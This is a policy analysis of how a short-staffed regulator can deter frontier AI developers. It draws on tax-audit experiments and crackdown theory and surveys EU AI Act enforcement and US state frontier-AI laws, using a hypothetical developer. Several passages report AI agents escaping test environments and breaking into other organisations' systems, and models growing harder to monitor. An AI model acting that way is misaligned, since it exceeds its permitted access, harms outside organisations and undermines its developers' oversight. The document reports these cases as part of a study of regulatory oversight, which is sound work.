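The model shows the direction of the effect but little about its speed. A patient firm may keep complying through a long silence because a finding would end its future profits. In one of Lukyanov's examples, his proof needs 575 silent periods to guarantee a violation if the firm values the next period at 90 per cent of the present one, and 9,892 if the figure is 99 per cent. He notes that these numbers are sufficient for his proof and don't predict when firms will start to cheat. With the same figures, one missed audit at high effort would cut the expected audit rate from 41 to 15 per cent, which is below the 22 per cent needed to deter a firm that ignores the future.

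Much of that patience comes from the assumption that detection ends the relationship, as it does for a contractor who loses the contract. A regulator that caught Larkfield would fine it, perhaps keep an AI model off the market for a while, and still be regulating it the next year. Lukyanov says routine penalties of this kind need a different model. Larkfield would then weigh the penalty against the gain at each release, as in the simplified example, and four silent years could be enough to end that patience.

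The firm must also know whether an audit has taken place. Larkfield knows whether inspectors have asked for its weights, but not whether officials have compared its safety report with a former employee's account. It may also be unclear whether a request for information counts as an inspection. Outsiders who see only fines can conclude even less, because an unfined company may be honest, lucky or unexamined. In one of Lukyanov's examples, the share of surviving strategic firms that face a constrained inspector rises after one period, but strategic firms facing constrained inspectors fall slightly as a share of all survivors, from 78.4 to 77.6 per cent, because honest firms survive too.

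In the model, capacity never changes, but real agencies hire and lose staff, so an old period without enforcement should count as weaker evidence about current capacity than a recent one. Inaction is also weak evidence in a regulator's first months, as at the European Union's AI Office now, because even a capable office needs time to open a case.

In the model, a constrained inspector detects violations as well as a functioning one when it does inspect. But an AI regulator might keep to its schedule by sending people who don't understand what they are looking at. Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* reports a laboratory tax experiment that varied the share of undeclared income that audits detected. Effective audits made people more compliant afterwards, and ineffective ones made them less compliant. Sending unqualified inspectors to end a period without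 inspections could therefore backfire.

### What happened when tax offices announced audits

Tax authorities have run several randomised trials of audit threats on taxpayers, which show how people react to the threat before any audit takes place. Nobody has run a similar trial on AI developers.

In January 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file, and it did begin examining all of them. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared the change in their income and tax from the previous year with the change in a control group. People with incomes up to $100,000 reported $1,131 more income than the control group and paid $87 more state tax, about 6 per cent in each case. The effect was largest among people who could more easily hide income. Those with business or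 farm income who paid estimated tax paid $186 more, while the others paid $36 more.

The sample had a much higher share of such people than the state did. After correcting for this, Coleman puts the average increase at $41, with a margin of error that includes zero. The balance due at filing, a more precise measure, still shows a clear rise. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod analysed the same experiment in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* and also found a much stronger effect among those with more opportunity to evade.

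*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment with about 42,800 taxpayers in which the Danish tax agency varied the odds of an audit. In 2007 the agency audited some of them thoroughly and without warning, and did not audit the rest. The next year it told one group of employees that it would certainly audit their returns, told a second group that it would audit half of them, and sent a third group no letter. People who received a letter were more likely to correct their income upwards, and the threat of a certain audit had the stronger effect. Taxpayers audited in the first year also reported more income in the second. Kleven and colleagues conclude that people revise their estimate of the risk after an audit, much as Lukyanov's firm does.

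*Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2017) found that firms in Uruguay paid more tax when told the risk of an audit, regardless of how high the stated risk was. The tax authority sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some letters contained only general information. Others also gave the probability of an audit and the size of the penalty, and the firms that received these went on to pay about 6.3 per cent more tax. To vary the figures without lying, the researchers calculated them from random samples of 50 similar firms, so one owner might read 8 per cent and another 15. The higher figures had no greater effect. In a separate group, the authority threatened audits with a probability of either 25 or 50 per cent, and the higher probability again had no greater effect.

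A survey some months later found that the owners who had received the statistics thought an audit less likely than those who hadn't, yet their firms paid more tax. A company weighing the odds would have paid less after lowering its estimate. Bérgolo and colleagues think that mentioning audits frightened the owners, who then neglected the probabilities.

An experiment in Liberia comes closest to testing a threat from a regulator with little capacity. Only about 5 per cent of taxable properties in the capital, Monrovia, were on the tax register. The tax authority needed a court ruling to close or seize a property, so in practice it sent repeated letters, made visits and, at most, posted a notice of delinquency on the building for 72 hours. For *Becoming Legible to the State*, Okunogbe (2021) helped the authority build a new property database and then tested different letters on owners who had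 never paid.

The payment rate was 2.2 per cent among owners who received a generic letter and 9.7 per cent among those whose letter also contained their name, a photograph of the property and the legal penalties. Neither the name and photograph alone nor the penalties alone had a significant effect. In a second experiment, Okunogbe sent the personal details and the penalties to owners who had paid before and then stopped, and 21 per cent paid. The rate was 7 percentage points higher among those who were also told that their property would be in the next batch for enforcement unless they paid.

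A weak authority can evidently gain something from a threat, and the effect in the first experiment lasted at least three years. But the authority in Monrovia showed each owner a photograph it could have obtained only by sending somebody to the building, so its letter was more than a bluff. Even so, about nine in ten owners in the first experiment and seven in ten in the second didn't pay.

### Would frontier developers react like taxpayers?

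Minnesota's high earners are probably the group in these experiments most like a well-advised company, and they did not pay more on average after the threat. For people with incomes above $100,000, Coleman found an average fall of $288 in tax relative to the control group, but the standard error was $2,482, so the estimate is almost uninformative. A test less sensitive to extreme incomes showed a modest negative effect. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, describe the fall in reported income as sharp, but Kleven and colleagues point out that it was not statistically significant. The group had only 582 members, including the controls. These results are weak evidence that threats backfire on high earners and provide no evidence that they work.

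Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that high earners treat an audit as a negotiation. If so, a low figure on the tax return is an opening bid. Larkfield could treat a notice of inspection the same way. Its lawyers might narrow the claims in the safety report, tell staff to write less down, and prepare one or two concessions to offer the inspectors. The company's documents would then make it look more careful, even though it hadn't tested anything more thoroughly.

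The fear of audits that worked in Uruguay may also be weaker in a large company. The firms there paid an average of $11,800 a year in tax, and the letter went to the owner, who would have to face the auditor. At Larkfield, a decision to skip tests would pass through engineers, lawyers and a finance department, and somebody would ask how many inspectors the regulator has. Executives can be afraid too, especially of personal liability or a scandal, so the effect might not disappear. But it would be rash to base an inspection policy on the hope that a frontier developer can't estimate its chance of being inspected.

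Larkfield can also estimate the regulator's capacity from its budget, without waiting several years to see whether it carries out inspections. If a thorough examination of one model takes 48 people and the agency employs 30, Larkfield can dismiss the threat. Job advertisements, annual reports and answers to parliament provide more information. But Larkfield has to watch what the regulator does to learn whether its staff are any good, whether they will get access to the weights, and whether ministers will support them against a company that threatens to move its investment elsewhere.

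Because there are so few developers, news about who has or hasn't been inspected also travels quickly. Suppose five developers compare notes, each starting with the same 30 per cent estimate as Larkfield, and a functioning regulator inspects each of them independently with probability 50 per cent a year. A year without any visits would raise their estimate to 89 per cent, as much as five years without a visit would at Larkfield alone. If the regulator instead visited just one of the five and the others heard about it, the estimate would be 47 per cent. Tax offices are rarely helped or hurt by such news, because most taxpayers don't know who else was audited.

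In the Danish study, auditors found that people had evaded tax on about 37 per cent of the income that they were responsible for reporting themselves, but on only 0.3 per cent of the income that employers, banks and others reported for them. Overall evasion was low because 95 per cent of all income was reported by others, so most of the compliance had little to do with the threat of an audit. An AI regulator still relies mainly on what developers report about themselves, so its threats need to affect behaviour far more than the Danish audit letters did.

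### Making a limited threat credible

Keeping the number of inspectors secret helps a short-staffed regulator only if companies overestimate it. The owners in Uruguay apparently did, since the true statistics lowered their estimate of the risk. But the number is hard to hide from developers that follow the agency closely, and hiding it suggests a shortage, because an agency with plenty of inspectors has good reason to say so. Hiding which models the inspectors will examine, however, is useful whatever the agency's capacity.

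Publishing a probability is more honest, but the probability is hard to verify. If a regulator promises to inspect each release with a probability of 19 per cent and there are ten releases a year, it will by chance inspect none of them in about one year in eight. Developers would need many years of records to distinguish chance from a broken promise. If the regulator instead promised to inspect exactly two of the next ten releases, developers could tell whether it had kept its promise after the tenth.

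Breaking a precise promise damages a regulator's credibility more than breaking a vague one. Suppose a functioning regulator keeps a dated promise 95 per cent of the time and a constrained one 10 per cent. If Larkfield starts from the usual estimate of a 30 per cent chance that the regulator is constrained, a single missed date raises that estimate to 89 per cent, about as far as five silent years would. Keeping the date lowers it to 4 per cent. The regulator should therefore promise only the inspections it could carry out in a bad year, when some staff have left and a court case is occupying the rest, and carry out any others without promising them.

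A public lottery makes it difficult to drop an inspection quietly or to spare a favoured company. If the regulator draws the names in January, however, the developers it didn't draw can relax until December. It could instead hold the draw after the developers have filed their safety reports but before they release their models, when each has already either run the tests or skipped them. A regulator with staff for one inspection could truthfully tell five developers that it will draw one of them. Each then faces a 20 per cent chance of inspection, slightly more than the 18.75 per cent needed to deter Larkfield. The Danish letters announcing an audit of half the group made a similar threat. Telling all five that an inspection was certain would probably deter them more strongly the first time, but four of them would soon know that the regulator had lied.

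If capacity is too small even for that, spreading it evenly may deter nobody. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives the example of 100 citizens, half of whom never commit crimes. The other half do unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people and can't tell the two halves apart. If they check at random, everyone has a 50 per cent chance of being checked, so all 50 potential offenders commit a crime. If half of each group has brown eyes and the other half blue, and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, only the 25 blue-eyed potential offenders commit a crime. The crime rate falls from 50 to 25 per cent with the same number of checks.

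The police can choose the group arbitrarily, but they must announce the crackdown in advance and carry it out, so they are not bluffing. An older view in criminology, which Eeckhout and colleagues reject as a basis for their theory, is that a crackdown works by making offenders overestimate the risk after it has ended. Its best-known advocate, Lawrence Sherman, recommended that police follow a well-publicised crackdown by secretly reducing policing, and warned that the bluff would stop working if they overused it. A regulator's bluff would probably stop working quickly on five developers with good lawyers.

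Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory on speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003, covering 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. The police announced where and roughly when they would use radar, planning these announcements at least a month ahead, and moved the checks around with little regard to where people were most likely to speed. By comparing drivers on announced and unannounced stretches, the researchers estimated that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement was close to its cost. In their theory, whether crackdowns are the better policy depends on how offenders respond to each increase in the risk of being caught. Concentrating checks helps most when a small increase in that risk has little effect and a larger one has a lot.

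The regulator in the earlier example has staff to inspect 20 per cent of releases, which is enough to deter Larkfield from skipping the biology tests but not from also understating the size of a training run. If the regulator divides its inspections in proportion to the rate needed to deter each violation, it checks about 13 per cent of releases for the first and 7 per cent for the second. Both rates are too low, so Larkfield commits both violations. If the regulator instead announces that it will use all its inspections this year to check biology tests, Larkfield runs the tests and understates only the training run.

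Crackdowns also work only if offenders can't move out of the targeted group. A driver can avoid a crackdown on one road by taking another, and a developer that hears of a crackdown in the spring can postpone its release until the summer. A crackdown on a particular duty is harder to escape, because Larkfield can't easily build a frontier model that the biology rules don't cover. The regulator still has to leave some duties uncovered, and developers will know which ones. That is tolerable for late paperwork, but much less so for the security of the weights, because a crackdown the next year can't undo a theft during the uncovered year.

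## What can the European Union inspect, and what has it done so far?

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to a frontier developer's model, including its weights, and fine the developer if it refuses. The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026 and uses them through its AI Office. By late November the office had sent written questions to more than 30 companies, and it was still questioning two of them about models that had broken into other organisations' computers.

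### From a duty to a fine

The Act's duties for frontier developers apply to general-purpose AI models, typically large models that generate text, images or video. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that Article 53 requires the provider of such a model to document technical information about it. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the European Commission defines as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Larkfield's model would almost certainly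 be classed as having systemic risk.

A provider can show that it complies by signing a voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

Enforcement usually begins with a request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's official text, lets the Commission ask Larkfield for the documents it keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Larkfield's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but Larkfield remains responsible for their answers.

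If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts advising the Commission. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It may also demand access to the model through an API, the interface other software uses to query it, or by further technical means, including source code.

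The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what this access can include. Officials can ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They can also ask for every level of access that Larkfield gives its own employees. They can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, which should prevent the very low query limits that outside testers have complained about. They can also make Larkfield turn off logs that would show what the officials tested.

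The rules on outside experts are stricter. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against the most experienced testers, who have usually worked under agreements with developers. To save time, the Commission may keep a standing list of experts or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its documentation duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so an office without the staff to evaluate a model cannot use that power. The article sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider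 before requesting any of these measures, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers during that dialogue binding.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must first make an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

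Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that businesses have under Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product surveillance, according to a recital on Springlex, an online copy of the Act. In a case that may end in a fine, the implementing regulation would give Larkfield at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and let it ask to see the documents behind them. Only outside lawyers and experts would see the full versions of documents containing other companies' secrets. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years, so a small office can work slowly and still impose a fine.

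A provider of general-purpose AI models can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It can incur a fine for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a measure, or withholding access to a model, but only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

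The cap on fines is the same in each case, which gives a company with something serious to hide a reason to refuse access. Suppose Larkfield has skipped its biology tests, and an evaluation would have a 50 per cent chance of revealing this. If it did, Larkfield would lose $3.2 billion through a fine and a market restriction. Granting access would therefore cost Larkfield $1.6 billion on average, while the fine for refusing is at most $1.2 billion. To make refusal unattractive, the Commission would have to tell developers that it will restrict a model it can't examine.

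### Interviews, visits and "simple" requests

The two articles on requests and evaluations and the implementing regulation do not expressly allow officials to interview Larkfield's staff about a model or to enter its offices without notice. The Commission must issue a decision with a deadline before it gets access to a model, so Larkfield always has some warning. Officials can ask who approved a release and who objected, but Larkfield will answer in writing, probably after its lawyers have edited the response.

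The AI Office has wider powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on models. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, Article 75a lets officials interview people and inspect premises when the office has exclusive responsibility for a system. Such systems include those that a company builds on its own model.

| Power | General-purpose model | AI system for which the office has exclusive responsibility |
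|---|---|---|
| Written request | Provider must answer | Provider must answer only a request made by decision |
| Staff interviews | No express power | Yes |
| Visits to premises | No express power | Yes |

Officials could therefore visit Larkfield to investigate its chatbot but not the model inside it. It is unclear whether they could use what they learned there in a case about the model.

A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. A request made by decision is compulsory. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". Yet the AI Office titled its first requests to model providers "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests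 for information*. A developer that declined because of the title would be taking a considerable risk, although it might argue in court that its mistake was not negligent.

### Models that the Act may not reach

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have a longer transition. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the start of full enforcement for them. This matters less at the frontier than it might seem, because a developer that releases a major model every 110 days, the pace cited earlier, would have released four more by December 2026.

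The Act's treatment of models before release is a bigger problem. The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, the definition of a general-purpose model should also exclude models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes both passages. On a strict reading, Larkfield could test a dangerous model for months before any of its duties under the Act began.

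Under the Commission's 2024 guide, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act therefore probably applies if Larkfield's engineers let the new model manage the company's servers, even before any customer has seen it. It is much less clear whether the Act applies if they use the model to write code for its successor, because Larkfield can call that research and development.

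In July 2026 an OpenAI agent (a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction) escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Because the developers were testing in both cases, the Commission's power to act against them may depend on how it interprets the research exemption.

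Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act is enforceable from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, as The New Indian Express reported in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. An official gave a slightly different account in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they become applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

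This makes sense as policy, because an escaped model can do the same damage whether or not it is for sale. The Commission may find it harder to defend in court. Many of the Act's duties depend on placing a model on the market, and losing control of a test does not do that. Lawyers contest the Commission's reach on this ground, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission has a stronger case if the company was already selling the tested model in the EU, because the duties in Article 55 already applied.

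Even if the courts accept the Commission's reading, the Act would begin to apply when a model escapes, so the AI Office couldn't check beforehand whether Larkfield's test environment would contain it. The urgent power to keep a model off the market has a similar weakness, because the Commission must first find an apparent violation, and before release there may be no duties to violate.

OpenAI could also challenge a fine for what it did in July. Its duties for its newer models had applied since August 2025, but the break-in happened weeks before the Commission could impose fines. A case about weak containment that continued into August would be easier to bring. The implementing regulation provides for continuing violations by starting the five-year limitation period on the day they end.

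### The record up to December 2026

For a year after 2 August 2025, developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. In August 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission was relying on alerts from the scientific panel to investigate possible violations during that year. But the Commission was still recruiting the panel, and its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before the year ended. Mätzler describes the office's approach to providers in this period as very cooperative.

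As part of this cooperation, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them, officials said in Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally. But the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, told Soares that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face break-in with silence.

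The EU sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, and 29 August was a Saturday. The detailed rules for evaluations and fines had taken effect only two weeks earlier, on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

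Accounts also differ on how many companies received which questions. Borak counts more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 others received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq instead reports that more than 30 received the copyright questions. Virkkunen is in a position to know, and her figures fit Borak's total better.

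Some developers received no request. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't infer from a missing request that the office has neglected a company.

The safety questions covered how developers protect their models, what independent evaluations they arrange, and how they monitor a model's use once it is on the market. Virkkunen said the Commission had enclosed guidance on carrying out an external evaluation, because the models had become hard to assess. Inspectors still lack an agreed standard, and this guidance is a start on one.

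The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. TVN24 reported that they also included Chinese companies. Also on 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, self-improving AI systems and model monitoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

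Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the break-ins. Constantin, who summarises the report but notes that her outlet had not verified it, writes that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The word "investigation" may overstate what has happened, because the Commission can request information without opening the formal proceedings that may lead to a fine, and none of these accounts mentions such proceedings.

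In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These requests suggest that the office had read the earlier material closely enough to see what was missing.

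Neither Uuk's survey of 24 November nor the opening of Mätzler's article of 2 December mentions a model evaluation, an order or a fine. The EU could be evaluating a model confidentially. But in an open letter described by Uuk, three civil-society groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell were still urging the EU to go beyond requests and use evaluations, market removal and fines.

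Written questions reach many companies at little cost, but they rarely uncover what a company wants to hide. If every developer received a request after each release and the answers exposed one violation in ten, the chance of detection would be the same as in the earlier inspection example, where the fine alone was too small to stop Larkfield from skipping its biology tests. Requests would deter Larkfield much more if it believed officials would check some answers against the model itself.

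### Too few testers, and a model they couldn't get

About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. At the end of July, a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in the safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The New Indian Express later put the total at around 125, possibly because people had left or were counted differently.

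The safety team has fewer than four people for each of the roughly 10 companies that received safety questions. Stein and colleagues estimate that examining a model for one threat takes up to a dozen auditors. At a dozen per threat, the whole team could examine one model for three threats at once if it did nothing else. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 went to the safety team, which is unlikely, it could handle only about six single-threat examinations at once. Benifei says the staffing is nowhere near enough for the risks.

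The 60 members of the scientific panel can help, but they are advisers with other jobs, mostly at universities. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. They may be most useful in helping the office decide where to look. A majority of the panel can send the Commission a qualified alert, after which the Commission can request information, evaluate a model or demand measures. If a third of its members (20 people) authorise it, the panel can also seek information from a developer through the Commission. Mätzler adds that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

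The EU struggled to get access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and more staff would not have solved that problem. In May 2026, before access became compulsory, KFGO, an American radio station, quoted Regnier as saying that OpenAI was offering the Commission access on its own initiative, while "good exchanges" with Anthropic had not reached the point where he could speculate about access. By June Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which supports the Commission. But after American export control orders, it took months for the EU to test the model.

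Virkkunen pointed out in June that access would become mandatory in August where the Commission needed it. That is enough when a developer is merely reluctant, but it may not be when the American government forbids the developer to share the model, because the developer would then have to break either American or EU law. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, and a developer under an American order would have a credible defence. An EU official told The New Indian Express that access could become a problem again. Members of the European Parliament were worried enough to question Anthropic about it at a hearing on 14 July. White describes the hearing in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* as concerned with American control over frontier models.

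### Use the powers early, or talk first?

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders asking them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. By her count, only about 35 people work on enforcement. She wants them to focus on the few providers with the most capable models and to act before a major incident, since biological risks may give no visible warning.

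Lukyanov's model of audit silence gives Touzet some support. However, the office is only four months into enforcement, and the recipients of its August requests know that it is active. They don't yet know whether it can evaluate a frontier model, because it hasn't publicly done so. Touzet's six-month period ends in early February 2027.

The Commission told Soares that it wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and there is a reasonable case for this. Developers know far more about their models than the office does, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents before the office could fine them. If every disclosure led to a penalty, their lawyers would advise them to disclose less. The law on testing is also unsettled, and losing a rushed first case in court could weaken the Commission's position against every developer. The Act allows a structured dialogue before a request for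 information, a demand for access or a corrective measure.

But dialogue did not get the Commission what it needed in either of the difficult cases so far. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after the break-ins were insufficient, and the EU had to wait months to test Mythos. Dialogue probably works best when developers believe the Commission will use its powers if they stop cooperating.

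Politics may give companies reason to doubt that the EU will use its full powers, and a larger staff would not remove that doubt. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The official who spoke to The New Indian Express admitted that the EU may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology.

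The office could begin by evaluating one model for a single threat, before it tries to fine anyone. If it chose a model already on the EU market, the research exemption would not be an obstacle. The evaluation would take up to a dozen people, about a third of the safety team, or perhaps fewer if members of the scientific panel helped. The company would have no penalty to contest unless it refused access or the evaluators found a violation. Other developers would learn whether the office can obtain a model's weights and has people who know how to test them.

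## What do American laws and company pledges require, and who checks?

American states rely mostly on what frontier developers publish and report about themselves. California's rules have applied since January 2026, and New York's begin in January 2027. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit, but only from 2028. Congress has not agreed on a federal law. The closest thing to a national rule is an accord with no legal force that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

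### What the states require

The three states' laws cover almost the same companies because their thresholds are materially identical, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Larkfield, with $40 billion, is far above that line. A company with $400 million in revenue and an equally capable model would have to publish a basic report on the model and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. California's legislators conceded that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that addressing those risks may require another law, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's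 *California SB 53* (2025).

The framework is the core of all three laws. Larkfield must describe in it how the company finds and reduces catastrophic risks, then publish the framework and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and if the incident would involve the model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Larkfield sets its own thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous, so officials can penalise it for breaking its framework but would struggle to penalise it for writing a lax one.

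| Law | Who is covered | What they must show | Who sees the evidence | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Framework, model reports, incidents | Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same, plus registration | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
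| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | Auditor sees unredacted material; state receives a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want a state designation | Expertise, methods, independence | Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
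| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits compliance with state law on AI | Registration, signed reports, ten years of records | The same agency, after a complaint | Removal from the register | January 2029 |

State laws address internal use more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. In Illinois, Larkfield must assess the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and must normally send the state a summary every three months. California also requires such summaries. But Larkfield writes them itself, and state officials have no independent evidence to check them against.

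Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. All three shorten this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the definition of an incident is narrow. In Illinois, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to undermine the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so a similar one might go unreported under the Illinois rules unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

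New York may end up with the most capable regulator of the three. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the state's law close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law gives the Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with the kind of continuous oversight that Wills recommends for AI. What its new office can demand from Larkfield will depend heavily on the rules it writes. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill would have given the state's Attorney General the developers' unredacted safety protocols. In the final version, the new office receives the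 developers' reports instead.

### An audit the state reads in redacted form

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. Larkfield may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking.

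The auditor has to report whether Larkfield has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. This is mainly a compliance audit. If Larkfield promises in its framework to run biology tests before each release, the auditor should find out whether it ran them. The text does not require the auditor to rerun the tests or examine the weights, although an ambitious auditor could argue that doing so is reasonably necessary.

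Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield must publish it with redactions and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the state's copy as the audit report, but the engrossed text and Latham & Watkins' account of the signed law both specify a redacted one. If the auditor found that Larkfield protects its weights badly, Larkfield could legitimately redact the finding to protect its cybersecurity, and neither the public nor the officials who enforce the law would see it. They would know that something was missing, because Larkfield must describe and justify each redaction. Larkfield must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the Attorney General could try to obtain it in a lawsuit.

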